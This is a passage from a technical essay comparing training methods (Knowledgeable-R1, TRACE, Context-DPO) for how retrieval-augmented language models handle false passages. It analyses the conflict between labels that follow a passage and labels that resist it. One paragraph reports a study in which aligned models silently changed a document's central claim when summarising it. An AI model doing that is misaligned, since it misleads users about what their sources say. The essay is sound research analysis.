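| 25% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 35% | 10.2 points | 1.6 points | 12.2 points |

The first two columns of gains use the same 256 Natural Questions questions, so each question counts for 0.4 points. On MacNoise, the discriminator's benefit there was three to six questions. It helped much more on TriviaQA. The discriminator still detected altered documents as well as before. On Natural Questions, 96% to 98% of the documents it flagged were altered, and it caught 63% to 69% of all altered documents.

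That could mean that the discriminator recognises falsehood even without mismatched names. But it could also do very well on MacNoise by detecting machine-written prose, because a language model rewrote only the false documents, while the true ones were still ordinary Wikipedia text. The prompt describes the language model as "a novel writing AI" and requests a rewrite in "a completely different style than the original document". A good control would be to have the language model rewrite true documents too, without changing their answers. Hong and colleagues report no such test, though they acknowledge that text from a language model may contain artefacts.

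Another of their experiments also suggests that discriminators detect traces of the alteration. They trained one discriminator on name swaps, one on MacNoise and one on both, and concluded that handling both kinds of alteration requires training on both. A discriminator that had learned to detect falsehood shouldn't need new examples for each method of alteration. If it has learned the style of the altered passages instead, it will accept a human writer's mistake and may flag a language model's accurate summary.

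### Rewarding answers from memory

Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference*, draws on the model's weights instead. It uses reinforcement learning and addresses a weakness in a standard procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same input, and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward. If the passage is false and every answer repeats it, all the answers earn nothing, so none earns more than the average and the model learns nothing from the example. The model may have the true answer in its weights but never generate it while the passage is in the input.

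Knowledgeable-R1 therefore also generates answers from the same model without the passage, and trains on three combinations of input and answer, which the paper calls policies.

| Policy | Input during training | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Question | Question alone |
| Context-aware | Question and passage | Question and passage |
| Robust parametric | Question and passage | Question alone |

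The robust parametric policy reuses an answer that the model gave without the passage, rather than generating a new one. It computes how probable that answer is when the passage is present, and raises this probability if the answer was right. After training, the model receives the question and passage as usual and answers once.

An answer earns its reward by matching the true answer. Training then converts rewards R into advantages:

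A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. A *local* advantage takes the mean over answers from the same policy. A *global* advantage takes it over a pool of context-aware and robust parametric answers, so that answers from the passage and answers from memory compete. Parametric answers get a local advantage, robust parametric answers a global one, and context-aware answers get the sum of both.

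In an example with invented numbers, the model answers a question four times from a false passage and four times from memory. All four passage answers are wrong, and three of the memory answers are right. Every passage answer has a local advantage of 0, so GRPO on its own would learn nothing from them. In the pool of eight, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The right memory answers get an advantage of about 1.3 and all the wrong answers get about −0.8, so training moves the model towards its memory when it sees this passage.

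Since passages help more often than they mislead, answers from memory would usually score lower than answers that use the passage, and training might eliminate them. To prevent this, Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies the negative advantages of memory answers by a number β, which it adjusts between 0.01 and 1 during training. On one set of ConFiQA questions, β fell from 0.23 at the first step to 0.01 by the eighth. From then on, a wrong answer from memory received one-hundredth of the normal penalty, while a right one kept its full reward. According to the paper, this biases the training somewhat but keeps memory available as a fallback.

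The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA with equal numbers of right and wrong passages. The next table sorts the test questions by whether the untrained model could answer without a passage and whether the passage was right. GRPO used the same data and also rewarded the true answer, so both columns show the effect of resist labels. The difference between the columns comes from adding the answers from memory.

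| Memory and passage | Single facts, GRPO | Single facts, Knowledgeable-R1 | Chained facts, GRPO | Chained facts, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 97.3% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 62.5% | 66.0% | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 72.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Both wrong | 8.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 22.6% |

The chained questions are those for which Bi and colleagues altered every fact in the chain. (The paper's heading assigns these figures to the chains with one altered fact, but they match its other results for the fully altered ones.)

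In the second row, the method raises the score by 33 points on chained questions but by only 3.5 on single facts, perhaps because GRPO had already produced most of the improvement there.

In the last row, the model gives the true answer in over a fifth of the chained cases where neither its memory nor the passage seemed to contain it. These cases make up about three-quarters of the chained questions with wrong passages and account for nearly half of the model's correct answers on them. Falling back on what the model could already recall can't explain the correct answers in these cases. Training also improved recall, raising the score without any passage from 25.9% to 36.7% on chains with one altered fact. The model may have picked up facts that recur in the test questions, or learned to phrase its answers like the reference answers. Either way, some of the improvement on wrong passages comes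 from better recall.

*Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) treats an untrained model's score without a passage as the upper limit for scores with a misleading passage. Qwen2.5-7B trained with Knowledgeable-R1, which the paper ranks as the best earlier method on this benchmark, exceeds that limit on chained questions but not on single facts. On chains with one altered fact, it scored higher with a wrong passage (43.9%) than without one (36.7%), probably because the rest of the passage is true and helps with the other steps. A model that rejected the whole passage would lose that help.

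Another experiment tests whether the model learns to recognise unreliable passages or only how often passages are wrong. The researchers varied the share of correct passages in training and tested the model on chains with one altered fact. Before training, the model scored 65.7% with correct passages and 13.5% with incorrect ones.

| Right passages in training | Right passage, GRPO | Right passage, Knowledgeable-R1 | Wrong passage, GRPO | Wrong passage, Knowledgeable-R1 |
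|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73.6% | 72.1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| 75% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 beats GRPO on wrong passages by 17 points when the training data have an even mix of right and wrong passages, and by 3 points when 99% of the passages are right. The paper concludes from the lead at 99% that the model has learned "a genuine decision boundary". But resistance grows steadily with the share of wrong passages, as it would if the model were learning a general rate of distrust or if it needed more examples to learn to recognise bad passages. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that resistance will be weak if the training data are about as clean as a well-kept document collection.

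### The cost when the passage is right

A model trained with resist labels to reject false passages might also reject true ones, but some of the evidence is reassuring. As wrong passages rose from 1% to 50% of the training data, scores on right passages rose by 4 points for GRPO and 3 for Knowledgeable-R1. Merely including wrong passages with the true answer as the target therefore did no harm on that test.

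The additional push towards memory can lower accuracy when memory is wrong and the passage is right. In these cases, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 3 points below GRPO on the fully altered chains, though it scored 1 point higher on single facts. The softened penalty accounts for much of this trade-off. Removing its adjustable β raised the model's score in these cases from 69.1% to 72.7%, but lowered its score when memory was right and the passage was wrong from 79.6% to 52.2%.

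*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* claims that its method, Knowledgeable-R1, causes no degradation when the retrieved text is accurate. That is correct relative to the untrained models, all of which did worse with right passages than their trained versions. But the fair comparison is with GRPO, which was trained on the same data. The paper reports results for both methods on four models, with three question sets each. With right passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored lower than GRPO in nine of the twelve comparisons, and 2.4 points lower on average across all twelve. With wrong passages, it scored higher in all twelve, by 8.3 points on average. If these averages held in use, Knowledgeable-R1's extra training to rely on memory would give it a higher average score than GRPO once more than about 23% of passages were wrong.

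The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, lost much more than the average. Its score on right passages in the fully altered set fell 10.8 points, from 70.6% to 59.8%, while the larger models lost at most 4.3 points on any set. A small model has less stored knowledge to use in place of a passage, so this sort of training probably helps it less and harms it more.

The loss of accuracy with right passages also depends on the weight given to the context-aware policy. Doubling that weight brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 78.0% with right passages and 32.7% with wrong ones on the fully altered chains, both higher than GRPO's 77.4% and 19.7%. The model was less resistant to wrong passages than with the default weight, which scored 37.3%.

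### Labelling which source was right

Huang and colleagues' method, TRACE, teaches the same behaviour by fine-tuning on written answers. For each training question, the model first answers without the passage, to estimate what it remembers. It then answers with the passage and defends or revises its answer over at most five rounds of debate, while a stronger model criticises it and a third model decides when to stop. They use the debate only to produce training data from the model's right answers, its wrong answers and the places where it switched between them.

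Huang and colleagues compare these results with the reference answer and give each training example a source label, which is *internal* if only memory supports the true answer, *external* if only the passage does, and *both* if both do. They leave out examples where neither does. The label affects how much weight the example has in training, but the model never sees it in its input, so it must still infer from the question and passage which source to use.

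The main part of the loss for one example is

L_CE(y⁺) + λ · L_UL(y⁻)

where y⁺ is a correct answer, y⁻ is a wrong answer from the debate and λ sets the strength of the second term. L_CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. L_UL averages −log(1 − p) over the words of the wrong answer, where p is the probability that the model gives each word. If the passage makes a false word 80% likely (an invented figure), the penalty for it is −ln 0.2, about 1.6, and at 10% it is only about 0.1. Fine-tuning on the correct answer alone lowers the probability of all other answers in general, whereas this term singles out the false answer that the passage encourages.

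Models trained this way often chose the right answer but stopped partway through it, writing "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", which exact match counts as wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore added another term that gives more weight to the last words of an answer and penalises stopping early.

The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The chained questions are again the fully altered ones.

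| Method | Single fact, right passage | Single fact, wrong passage | Chained facts, right passage | Chained facts, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passage | 31.7% | 32.3% | 24.7% | 25.8% |
| Untrained, with passage | 74.4% | 11.3% | 66.4% | 8.1% |
| GRPO | 80.0% | 26.0% | 77.4% | 19.7% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9% | 29.4% | 75.5% | 37.3% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 91.1% | 39.0% |

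On single-fact questions with a wrong passage, only TRACE scores higher than the untrained model answering without a passage. Knowledgeable-R1 scores more than twice as high as the untrained model reading the same passages, but still lower than the untrained model without them.

TRACE also scores higher than Knowledgeable-R1 on right passages, by 6 points on single facts and 16 on chains. The same training can therefore make a model more resistant to false passages and better at using true ones. The results were more mixed on Llama-3.1-8B. TRACE again scored well above GRPO on right passages, but on chains with one altered fact and wrong passages it scored 50.2%, compared with 55.4% for Knowledgeable-R1.

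Most of TRACE's 8-point lead over Knowledgeable-R1 on single facts with wrong passages came from finishing the answer rather than from choosing between sources. When Huang and colleagues removed the terms that encourage complete answers, TRACE's score on that set fell from 37.5% to 32.1%, almost exactly the untrained model's score with no passage. Removing the debate instead lowered TRACE's score only to 37.0%.

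The examples that Huang and colleagues exclude from training are common in their tests. The untrained model can answer from memory only 32.3% of the single-fact questions that come with wrong passages, so in about two-thirds of them neither its memory nor the passage supports the true answer. TRACE therefore doesn't train the model to handle these cases. A score of 37.5% is low because the model can't recall most of the facts tested, so it doesn't measure how readily the model believes false passages.

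Huang and colleagues illustrate the model's resistance with a question that asks for the native language of the head of government of Robert Evans's country of citizenship. The false passage describes Evans as Belgian. Knowledgeable-R1 accepts this and answers "Dutch", whereas the model trained with TRACE corrects his citizenship to American and answers "English". But the passage also connects Belgium with Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, and describes him as a native speaker of Puerto Rican Spanish. Even a reader who had never heard of Evans would have reason to doubt it. As with the discriminator, the model may be relying partly on the clumsiness of the alteration, which wouldn't be present in a competent lie or an honest mistake.

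### When the world has changed

A model that resists a passage may just be reciting what it memorized, which is wrong if the world has since changed, as when Jassy replaced Bezos as Amazon's CEO. Even models not trained to resist passages have trouble overriding stored knowledge. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites work showing that stored facts are still difficult to update, and that code models struggle to use a programming interface after it changes.

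*Resisting Contextual Interference* replies to this objection, which it calls the problem of overcorrection. If a reliable passage differs from memory because a fact has been updated (its example is a new capital city), the model should trust the passage more "due to its timeliness". To encourage this, the method gives answers from the passage both a local and a global advantage, and answers from memory only the global one, so training puts more emphasis on reading passages well.

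Removing the local advantage lowered the score on cases where memory is wrong and the passage is right, by 2 points on chained questions and 4 points on single facts. But the local advantage only compares answers from the passage with one another, and doesn't take into account dates or whether the fact can change. So the model learns that a passage is timely only if the training data contain timely passages that contradict its memory, with the passage's answer as the target.

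ConFiQA wasn't designed to test passages that report real changes. Its right passages describe established facts about well-known subjects. When the untrained model gets these questions wrong, it has usually, I think, either never learned the fact or made a mistake in the chain of reasoning, so it has no firm answer for the passage to overcome. After a real change, the model does have a firm answer, one that used to be true. The 3-point loss on questions where memory was wrong and the passage right is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained model would reject real news. The loss could be much larger there, because the wrong passages in training teach the model to trust its memory when a passage contradicts an answer it is confident in.

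The other tests have the same gap. Huang and colleagues test on the same data, and their *external* label covers any question that the model answered wrongly from memory, whether the fact was outdated or unknown to it. Hong and colleagues mention updated information as a cause of conflict, but all their altered documents are invented. *SPARK* (2026), a later method that uses Knowledgeable-R1 for comparison, says its training data teaches the model to rely on memory when memory is correct and on the passage when memory is wrong. That is the right aim, but a wrong memory need not be an outdated one here either.

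A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. An updated version of Lewis and colleagues' list of political offices would give questions whose answers changed after a model's training data ends. Each question could come with one passage naming the real successor and another naming an invented one. Neither Knowledgeable-R1 nor TRACE has been tested this way, so their results support resist labels for facts that stay the same but don't show what happens when facts change.

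## Why one model cannot satisfy both labels

Bi and colleagues trained models with follow labels on the passages in ConFiQA that were altered to be false, while Huang and colleagues and *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* used resist labels for the same passages.

In one passage, Bobby Moore is an American and Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The accompanying question is about the head of state of Moore's country.

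| | Follow label | Resist label |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Altered passage and question | Altered passage and question |
| Correct answer | Željko Komšić | Charles III |
| Wrong answer | Charles III | Željko Komšić |
| Method | Context-DPO | Knowledgeable-R1, TRACE |

Neither of the papers that use resist labels includes this item, but both score answers to ConFiQA's false passages against the true answer, which here is Charles III. A reader who believed the passage about Moore's citizenship but not about the presidency would answer Joe Biden, who was president when Bi and colleagues made the dataset, and would be wrong under both labels.

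Nothing in the input indicates which label applies. Bi and colleagues use only the passage and the question as input. The main prompt for Knowledgeable-R1 adds instructions about answer format, but none about whether to trust the passage.

Knowledgeable-R1 and Context-DPO also measure success in opposite ways. In the Knowledgeable-R1 evaluation, models are scored on how closely their answers agree with wrong passages, and a lower score is better. The Knowledgeable-R1 model scored 0.16, compared with 0.40 for the same model trained with GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning procedure. Context-DPO, by contrast, is designed to increase this kind of agreement.

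### One result, two verdicts

Context-DPO raised Llama-2-7B's rate of false answers on single-fact questions from 61.5% to 92.3% and lowered its rate of true answers from 25.6% to 3.3%. This is a large success under the follow label, but a loss of seven-eighths of the model's correct answers under the resist label. The other models changed in the same direction. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer despite a false passage. For chained questions, it covers only those with every fact altered.

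| Model | Single facts, before | Single facts, after | Chained facts, before | Chained facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.6% | 3.3% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.3% | 12.7% | 33.4% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.5% | 11.0% | 29.8% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 43.3% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 21.3% |

Llama-2-7B's rate of false answers on single facts rose by 30.8 points while its rate of true answers fell by 22.3, so the remaining 8.5 points came from responses that had contained neither answer.

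Bi and colleagues print responses to a passage that credits *The Silmarillion* to Hikaru Nakamura. Before training, Llama-3-8B replied that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote the book and that Nakamura didn't. After training, it named Nakamura. A resist label would make the first reply the training target.

These figures shouldn't be compared with the scores for Knowledgeable-R1 and TRACE. The later papers use newer models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, and score by exact match. Under exact match, untrained Llama-2-7B's rate of false answers would be 0.5% instead of 61.5%, because the model replies in full sentences. Also, neither paper's main comparison includes a model trained with Context-DPO. The reversal is therefore clearest within Bi and colleagues' results, where both rates come from the same responses.

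### What training on both labels produces

Someone might hope that a model trained on both kinds of data would learn a sensible compromise. Suppose the Moore passage and question appear many times in the training data, always in identical form. In a share *a* of the copies the target is Komšić, and in the rest it is Charles III. Let p be the probability that the model gives to Komšić and q the probability it gives to Charles III. The average loss in supervised fine-tuning, known as the cross-entropy, is

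L = −a ln p − (1 − a) ln q

Any probability on a third answer only raises the loss, so at the minimum q = 1 − p. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

−a/p + (1 − a)/(1 − p) = 0, and therefore p = a

The best the model can do is to reproduce the proportions of the labels. Its loss is then

H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

With equal numbers of both labels, the minimum loss is H(0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69. A larger model or longer training can't reduce it, because nothing in the input predicts the label.

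The resulting model isn't a useful compromise. If *a* is 0.8 and the system samples answers according to their probabilities, it will answer "Komšić" to about four users in five and "Charles III" to the rest. If it always picks the most probable answer, as in Huang and colleagues' tests, everyone gets "Komšić". Lowering *a* from 0.51 to 0.49 would then switch every answer to "Charles III".

A developer could easily miss this in the training records. ConFiQA's written answers spell out the chain of facts. For the Moore question, the faithful and stubborn versions both begin "Bobby Moore is a citizen of United", and the next word is "States" in the faithful version and "Kingdom" in the stubborn one. The two targets are identical before that word, and the words already written determine everything after it. The model can therefore bring the loss close to zero everywhere else, and the whole 0.69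 comes from that one word. Training software usually reports the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). Over a target of 30 tokens, an invented but realistic length, the average is 0.023, so the model appears to have learned its task almost perfectly.

Preference training has the same problem, but the result can be more extreme. Suppose a share *a* of the pairs prefer Komšić and the rest prefer Charles III. Define the margin m as the change in the log-odds of Komšić over Charles III since the start of training:

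m = ln (π_θ(Komšić | x) / π_ref(Komšić | x)) − ln (π_θ(Charles III | x) / π_ref(Charles III | x))

where π_θ is again the model in training, π_ref the frozen original and x the input. A pair that prefers Komšić contributes −ln σ(βm) to the DPO loss. A pair that prefers Charles III contributes −ln σ(−βm), since swapping the answers reverses the sign of the margin. The average is

L = −a ln σ(βm) − (1 − a) ln σ(−βm)

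Because σ(−βm) = 1 − σ(βm), this is the earlier loss with σ(βm) in place of p. The minimum is at σ(βm) = a, which means

m = ln(a / (1 − a)) / β

With equal numbers of pairs in each direction, m is zero, so the best solution keeps the model's original preference between the two answers. After training, Llama-2-7B would still favour the passage on single facts, and Qwen2-7B would still favour its memory.

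If *a* is 0.8 and β is 0.1, a common setting, then m = ln 4 / 0.1, about 13.9. The odds of Komšić over Charles III rise by a factor of e^13.9, roughly a million. Even if the original model gave Charles III 18 times the probability of Komšić (an invented figure), the trained model would give Komšić about 58,000 times the probability of Charles III. Fine-tuning on the same four-to-one mixture would produce odds of four to one.

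| Share of follow labels | Fine-tuning: best probability of Komšić | Fine-tuning: lowest loss | DPO: best margin, β = 0.1 | DPO: change in the odds of Komšić |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.50 | −13.9 | Divided by a million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | None |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.50 | 13.9 | Multiplied by a million |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Training moves towards these values, though a short run will stop well before a margin of 13.9. But they show that a minority of opposite pairs doesn't make a preference-trained model moderately cautious, because the model still follows the majority label in nearly every answer.

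Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the marked answer and 0 for anything else also favours the more common label. The expected reward, ap + (1 − a)q, is highest when the model puts all its probability on that label. When the two labels are equally common, every split of probability between the two answers has an expected reward of 0.5, so the reward favours neither.

This argument assumes that identical inputs appear with both labels. In a real merged dataset, most passages would appear only once, and a large model could memorize the label for each, so its training loss could fall below ln 2. But memorization wouldn't help with a new passage, because the model would not have seen its label or learned a rule for choosing one.

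Follow labels don't contradict one another, because the same question can have different targets when the passages differ. Contradictions appear only when the passages are pooled. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), which scores ConFiQA by the answer in whichever version of the passage it supplies, combined 1,000 examples and required that no subject and relation have two different values. Under that requirement, at most 356 of the examples could be altered ones. This limit doesn't apply to a model that reads one passage at a time, because it can take the value from that passage.

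### Labels that only seem to disagree

For most kinds of input, the recipes that use follow labels and those that use resist labels want the same behaviour.

| Input | Target with follow labels | Target with resist labels | Conflict over the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true passage | True answer | True answer | No |
| One irrelevant passage | Usually an answer that ignores the passage | True answer | No |
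| One counterfactual passage | Passage's false answer | True answer | Yes |
| A true and a counterfactual passage | Undefined, since the passages disagree | True answer | No |

Li and colleagues provide an example for the second row. The question is how British art has survived in Normandy, and the passage is about how Norman art has survived in Britain, mainly as stonework and metalwork. A model that copies from the passage answers "stonework or metalwork". Their model answers "In museums" and tags the passage as irrelevant. Researchers who use resist labels would also want the model not to answer "stonework or metalwork".

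The targets in that row can still differ, because Li and colleagues use the model's own closed-book answer. If that answer is wrong, merging their data with a resist recipe's would produce contradictory targets for the same input. This conflict is about whether fine-tuning should also correct the model's memory. Using either target for all irrelevant passages would resolve it without deciding how the model should treat false ones.

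The contradiction is confined to the third row, and a developer who wants both kinds of training can keep everything else from both.

### What could tell the cases apart

The labels in the third row become compatible if the input contains something that predicts which one applies. Call this feature s, and let a_s be the share of follow labels among inputs with a given value of s. The lowest possible loss is then

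Σ P(s) · H(a_s)

where P(s) is the share of inputs with that value. If the feature settles the label every time, each a_s is 0 or 1 and the minimum loss is zero. If the labels are evenly split overall and a two-valued feature predicts them correctly 90% of the time for either value, the minimum falls from 0.69 to about 0.33. A model that uses this feature and picks the more probable answer will match 90% of the labels.

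An instruction is one such feature. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) keeps the question and passage the same and changes only the instruction. The passage's answer counts as correct if the user asks for an answer strictly from the context, and the true answer does if the user asks for the facts. The source's name or a credibility label could serve the same purpose if the passages labeled "follow" came from trustworthy sources.

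A second document can also help a model reject a false passage. Both *Resisting Contextual Interference* and Huang and colleagues tested models on a mixture of true and false evidence from ConFiQA. Without additional training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 8% to 13% on the three sets of questions with only wrong evidence. After training with TRACE, it reached 90.6%. A correct passage supplies both the answer and a reason to doubt the false one, so even a model that doesn't know the answer can choose between them. It still has to choose correctly, and clumsy edits in the altered text may make that easier than it would be with real documents.

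The last candidate is the passage's plausibility, judged against the model's memory. This needs no extra text in the input, and there is evidence that models already respond to it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a dataset of paired documents that differ only in their central claim, which agrees with the model's memory in one version and contradicts it in the other. When asked to summarise the contradicting version, models that had been through alignment training (later training that shapes behaviour to human preferences) changed the claim without saying so. They did this more often when they reasoned first.

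Refusals provide further evidence. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer when a passage contains the answer and decline when it doesn't. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B wrongly declined 13.9% of the time on original passages that contained the answer, and declined 45.8% of the time on counterfactual ones. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the rate rose only from 5.4% to 8.0%. That fits the idea that a model needs some knowledge of the subject to find a passage suspicious. However, the rate didn't rise steadily with size, and the 32-billion-parameter model declined only 17.2% of the time on counterfactual passages. Awkward editing of the passages may also have caused some of the refusals.

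But plausibility can't reconcile the datasets as currently labeled. The passage about President Komšić is equally implausible whether its target is "Komšić" or "Charles III", so a_s does not change. The data would have to be relabeled, for instance by keeping follow labels for believable passages and giving resist labels to absurd ones. That rule would accept convincing lies and reject some surprising but true news. It would also have to handle passages like Moore's, which alters both the presidency, a fact that can change, and the citizenship of a man who died in 1993, which can't.

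A model can also fail to make good use of a feature that is present in the input. Zhang and colleagues paired each question with one passage that was sufficient to answer it and one that wasn't, so the correct behaviour always depended on what the passage contained. Of the 39 model configurations they tested, the best made the right choice on both passages for only 74.7% of questions on average. Training on more examples with answers made models answer better, but they also made up more answers when the passage was insufficient. More examples of declining had the opposite effect. The mixture of labels therefore still matters when the input separates the cases in principle, because the model treats any cases it can't tell apart in the way that was more common in training.

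### When the format gives the label away

The formula for the minimum loss applies to any feature, even one unrelated to trust. Suppose a developer merges the Context-DPO data with the Knowledgeable-R1 data. The Context-DPO inputs contain only a passage and a question, and the targets are plain sentences. The Knowledgeable-R1 inputs have the heading "Retrieved information" and ask for the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. The heading predicts the label perfectly, so the loss on the merged data can fall to zero. Test results on held-out examples from both datasets would also look excellent, because each example keeps its dataset's format.

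The model might have learned only to reject passages under this heading. An operator whose software happens to use a similar heading would then get "Charles III", while another who pastes in the bare text would get "Komšić", though neither chose that behaviour. With a third format, we could not predict whether the model would follow the passage or reject it.

None of these papers tests this by merging follow and resist data, but Zhang and colleagues found a close parallel. When the examples that trained a model to answer came from one source and those that trained it to decline came from another, the model could learn to recognise the source instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

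Adding an instruction to each dataset wouldn't be enough to prevent this. One fine-tuned comparison model in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper has a prompt that tells it to prioritise its internal knowledge over conflicting context. That instruction gives the model a real reason to answer "Charles III". But if the instruction always comes with answer tags and the follow examples never have them, a model could fit the training data equally well by reacting to the tags instead of obeying the instruction.

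The remedy is to vary the format independently of the instruction, which is supposed to determine the label. The Moore passage would appear in four versions, one for each combination of instruction and format, and the target would change only with the instruction. Each format would then have equal numbers of follow and resist labels, so a model that used only the format could not get its loss below ln 2, while one that used the instruction could reach zero. To test a model already trained on merged data, one can put the passage in the other dataset's format, keep the instruction the same, and see whether the answer changes.

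## What each label assumes about the user

Most people who ask a search assistant a question don't say whether the answer should come from the retrieved text, so the right answer can depend on what the user wants. In the altered biography of Roger Waters, for example, The Rolling Stones replace Pink Floyd as his band. If a user asks which band he was in, the right answer is The Rolling Stones if they want to know what the passage says, and Pink Floyd if they want to know which band he was actually in.

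| Request | Right answer | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "What does this document say?" | The Rolling Stones | Follow |
| "What is true?" | Pink Floyd | Resist |
| "Suppose this were so." | The Rolling Stones | Follow, for this question |
| "Answer from our company's handbook." | The Rolling Stones, if the handbook contains the passage | Follow |

Someone settling a bet wants the correct answer, "Pink Floyd". A copy editor checking the biography for mistakes wants to know what the document says, and might never find the error if the model answered "Pink Floyd".

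Neither label teaches a model to combine a user's supposition with facts from memory, which some questions require. For example, a novelist might imagine that Waters and Gilmour had played in The Rolling Stones and ask who their lead singer would have been. The answer is Mick Jagger, a name the model has to supply from memory while treating the false statement about the band as true.

A company handbook is unusual because it can make some of its own statements true. If it sets annual leave at 25 days, staff get 25 days. But it can't change facts about rock history. If a record shop's handbook contained the altered biography, an employee would get the answer they asked for, but they would probably also want a warning that it was false.

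### The request behind each recipe

Follow labels assume that a bare question with a passage is a request to report what the passage says. This is the convention in reading-comprehension tests, where the answers come from the text. Li and colleagues describe their task as reading comprehension, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, argue that in such tasks a model should always take its answer from the supplied text. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes another recipe of this kind, which includes passages that contradict common sense so that models can't rely on learned knowledge alone.

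Bi and colleagues make the assumption when they call answers "faithful" or "stubborn." They also group retrieved text with user instructions as context that a model should follow. But a user writes an instruction and wants the model to obey it, whereas a search component picks the retrieved text, which the user may never see.

A label's assumption about what the user wants matters once researchers falsify the passage, because a user who wants the truth and a user who wants a report of the passage then need different answers. The examples that researchers use to introduce the problem don't show this difference. Zhou and colleagues give GPT-3.5 a passage that names Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter, and it answers "Jack Dorsey". Musk held the post when they wrote, so "Elon Musk" was the right answer for both users.

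The other defence of follow labels is that the altered passage stands in for a newer, correct one. This defence depends on how reliable the sources are rather than on what the user is asking for.

Under resist labels, the same input is a request for the truth, and the passage is evidence that may be wrong. The wording of the questions supports this reading. "Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters were in which rock group?" doesn't mention a document, and someone who typed it into a search assistant would almost certainly want the name of the band. But the copy editor could easily type the same words after pasting in the biography, and resist labels don't cover that case.

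### A novel, a drug leaflet and a price list

In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 American presidential election, which Franklin Roosevelt won in reality. A student writing about the book who pastes in a chapter and asks who won the election wants the answer "Lindbergh", but a model trained with resist labels might answer "Roosevelt". If a search on American history returned the same chapter, however, the right answer would be "Roosevelt".

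Suppose an old leaflet for a painkiller allows eight tablets a day and the current one allows six (invented figures). A patient who asks how many tablets they can take needs the answer "six", and a model trained with follow labels could harm them by repeating the limit in the old leaflet. A lawyer investigating what the manufacturer told patients ten years ago needs "eight". Resist labels protect the patient only if the model remembers the current limit. If it remembers the old limit and the search returns the new leaflet, resisting the leaflet could lead the patient to take too many tablets.

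An internal price list causes a different problem for resist labels, because nothing in it is false. A software company might charge the public 60 euros for a licence and resellers 40. Suppose a salesperson who deals with resellers asks what the licence costs, and the search returns the internal list, but the model has memorized the public price. If the training data counted the public price as the true answer, the model would learn to reject a correct document. Both prices are correct, but for different customers, so a member of the public who asked the company's chatbot the same question should be told 60 euros, even if the chatbot had retrieved the internal list.

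### Putting the request into words

All these cases become easier if the user says where the answer should come from. Zhou and colleagues found an early way to do this by rewriting the prompt, without training the model. Their opinion-style prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the question. They reasoned that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but have to read what Bob said to find out what he thinks. A plainer version adds "based on the given text" to the question.

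They tested GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions passages altered by entity substitution, using only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage.

| Wording of the prompt | Passage's false answer | Memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| "Based on the given text" | 71.9% | 14.4% |
| "In Bob's opinion" | 79.4% | 9.8% |
| "In Bob's opinion", with an instruction to read the text | 79.1% | 7.9% |

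The share of memorised answers fell to 2.8% when the most detailed prompt also included solved examples with altered passages and their false answers. Adding solved examples with unaltered passages to the plain prompt raised the share from 32.1% to 49.4%, perhaps because those examples are as consistent with answering from memory as with answering from the passage. When the passage was true, the new wording changed the share of right answers by less than two points.

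Zhou and colleagues present these results as an improvement in faithfulness. In one of their examples, an altered passage says that Bosco headlined the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show, and they count "Lady Gaga" as a wrong answer. But adding "in Bob's opinion" changes the question. Lady Gaga did headline the show, but according to Bob it was Bosco, so a model that answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain question and "Bosco" to the question about Bob would be right both times. On this reading, the experiment shows that GPT-3.5 often distinguished between the two questions, which is a useful ability. Context-DPO, Bi and colleagues' training method, works against this ability by training the model to answer the plain question as though it were about Bob.

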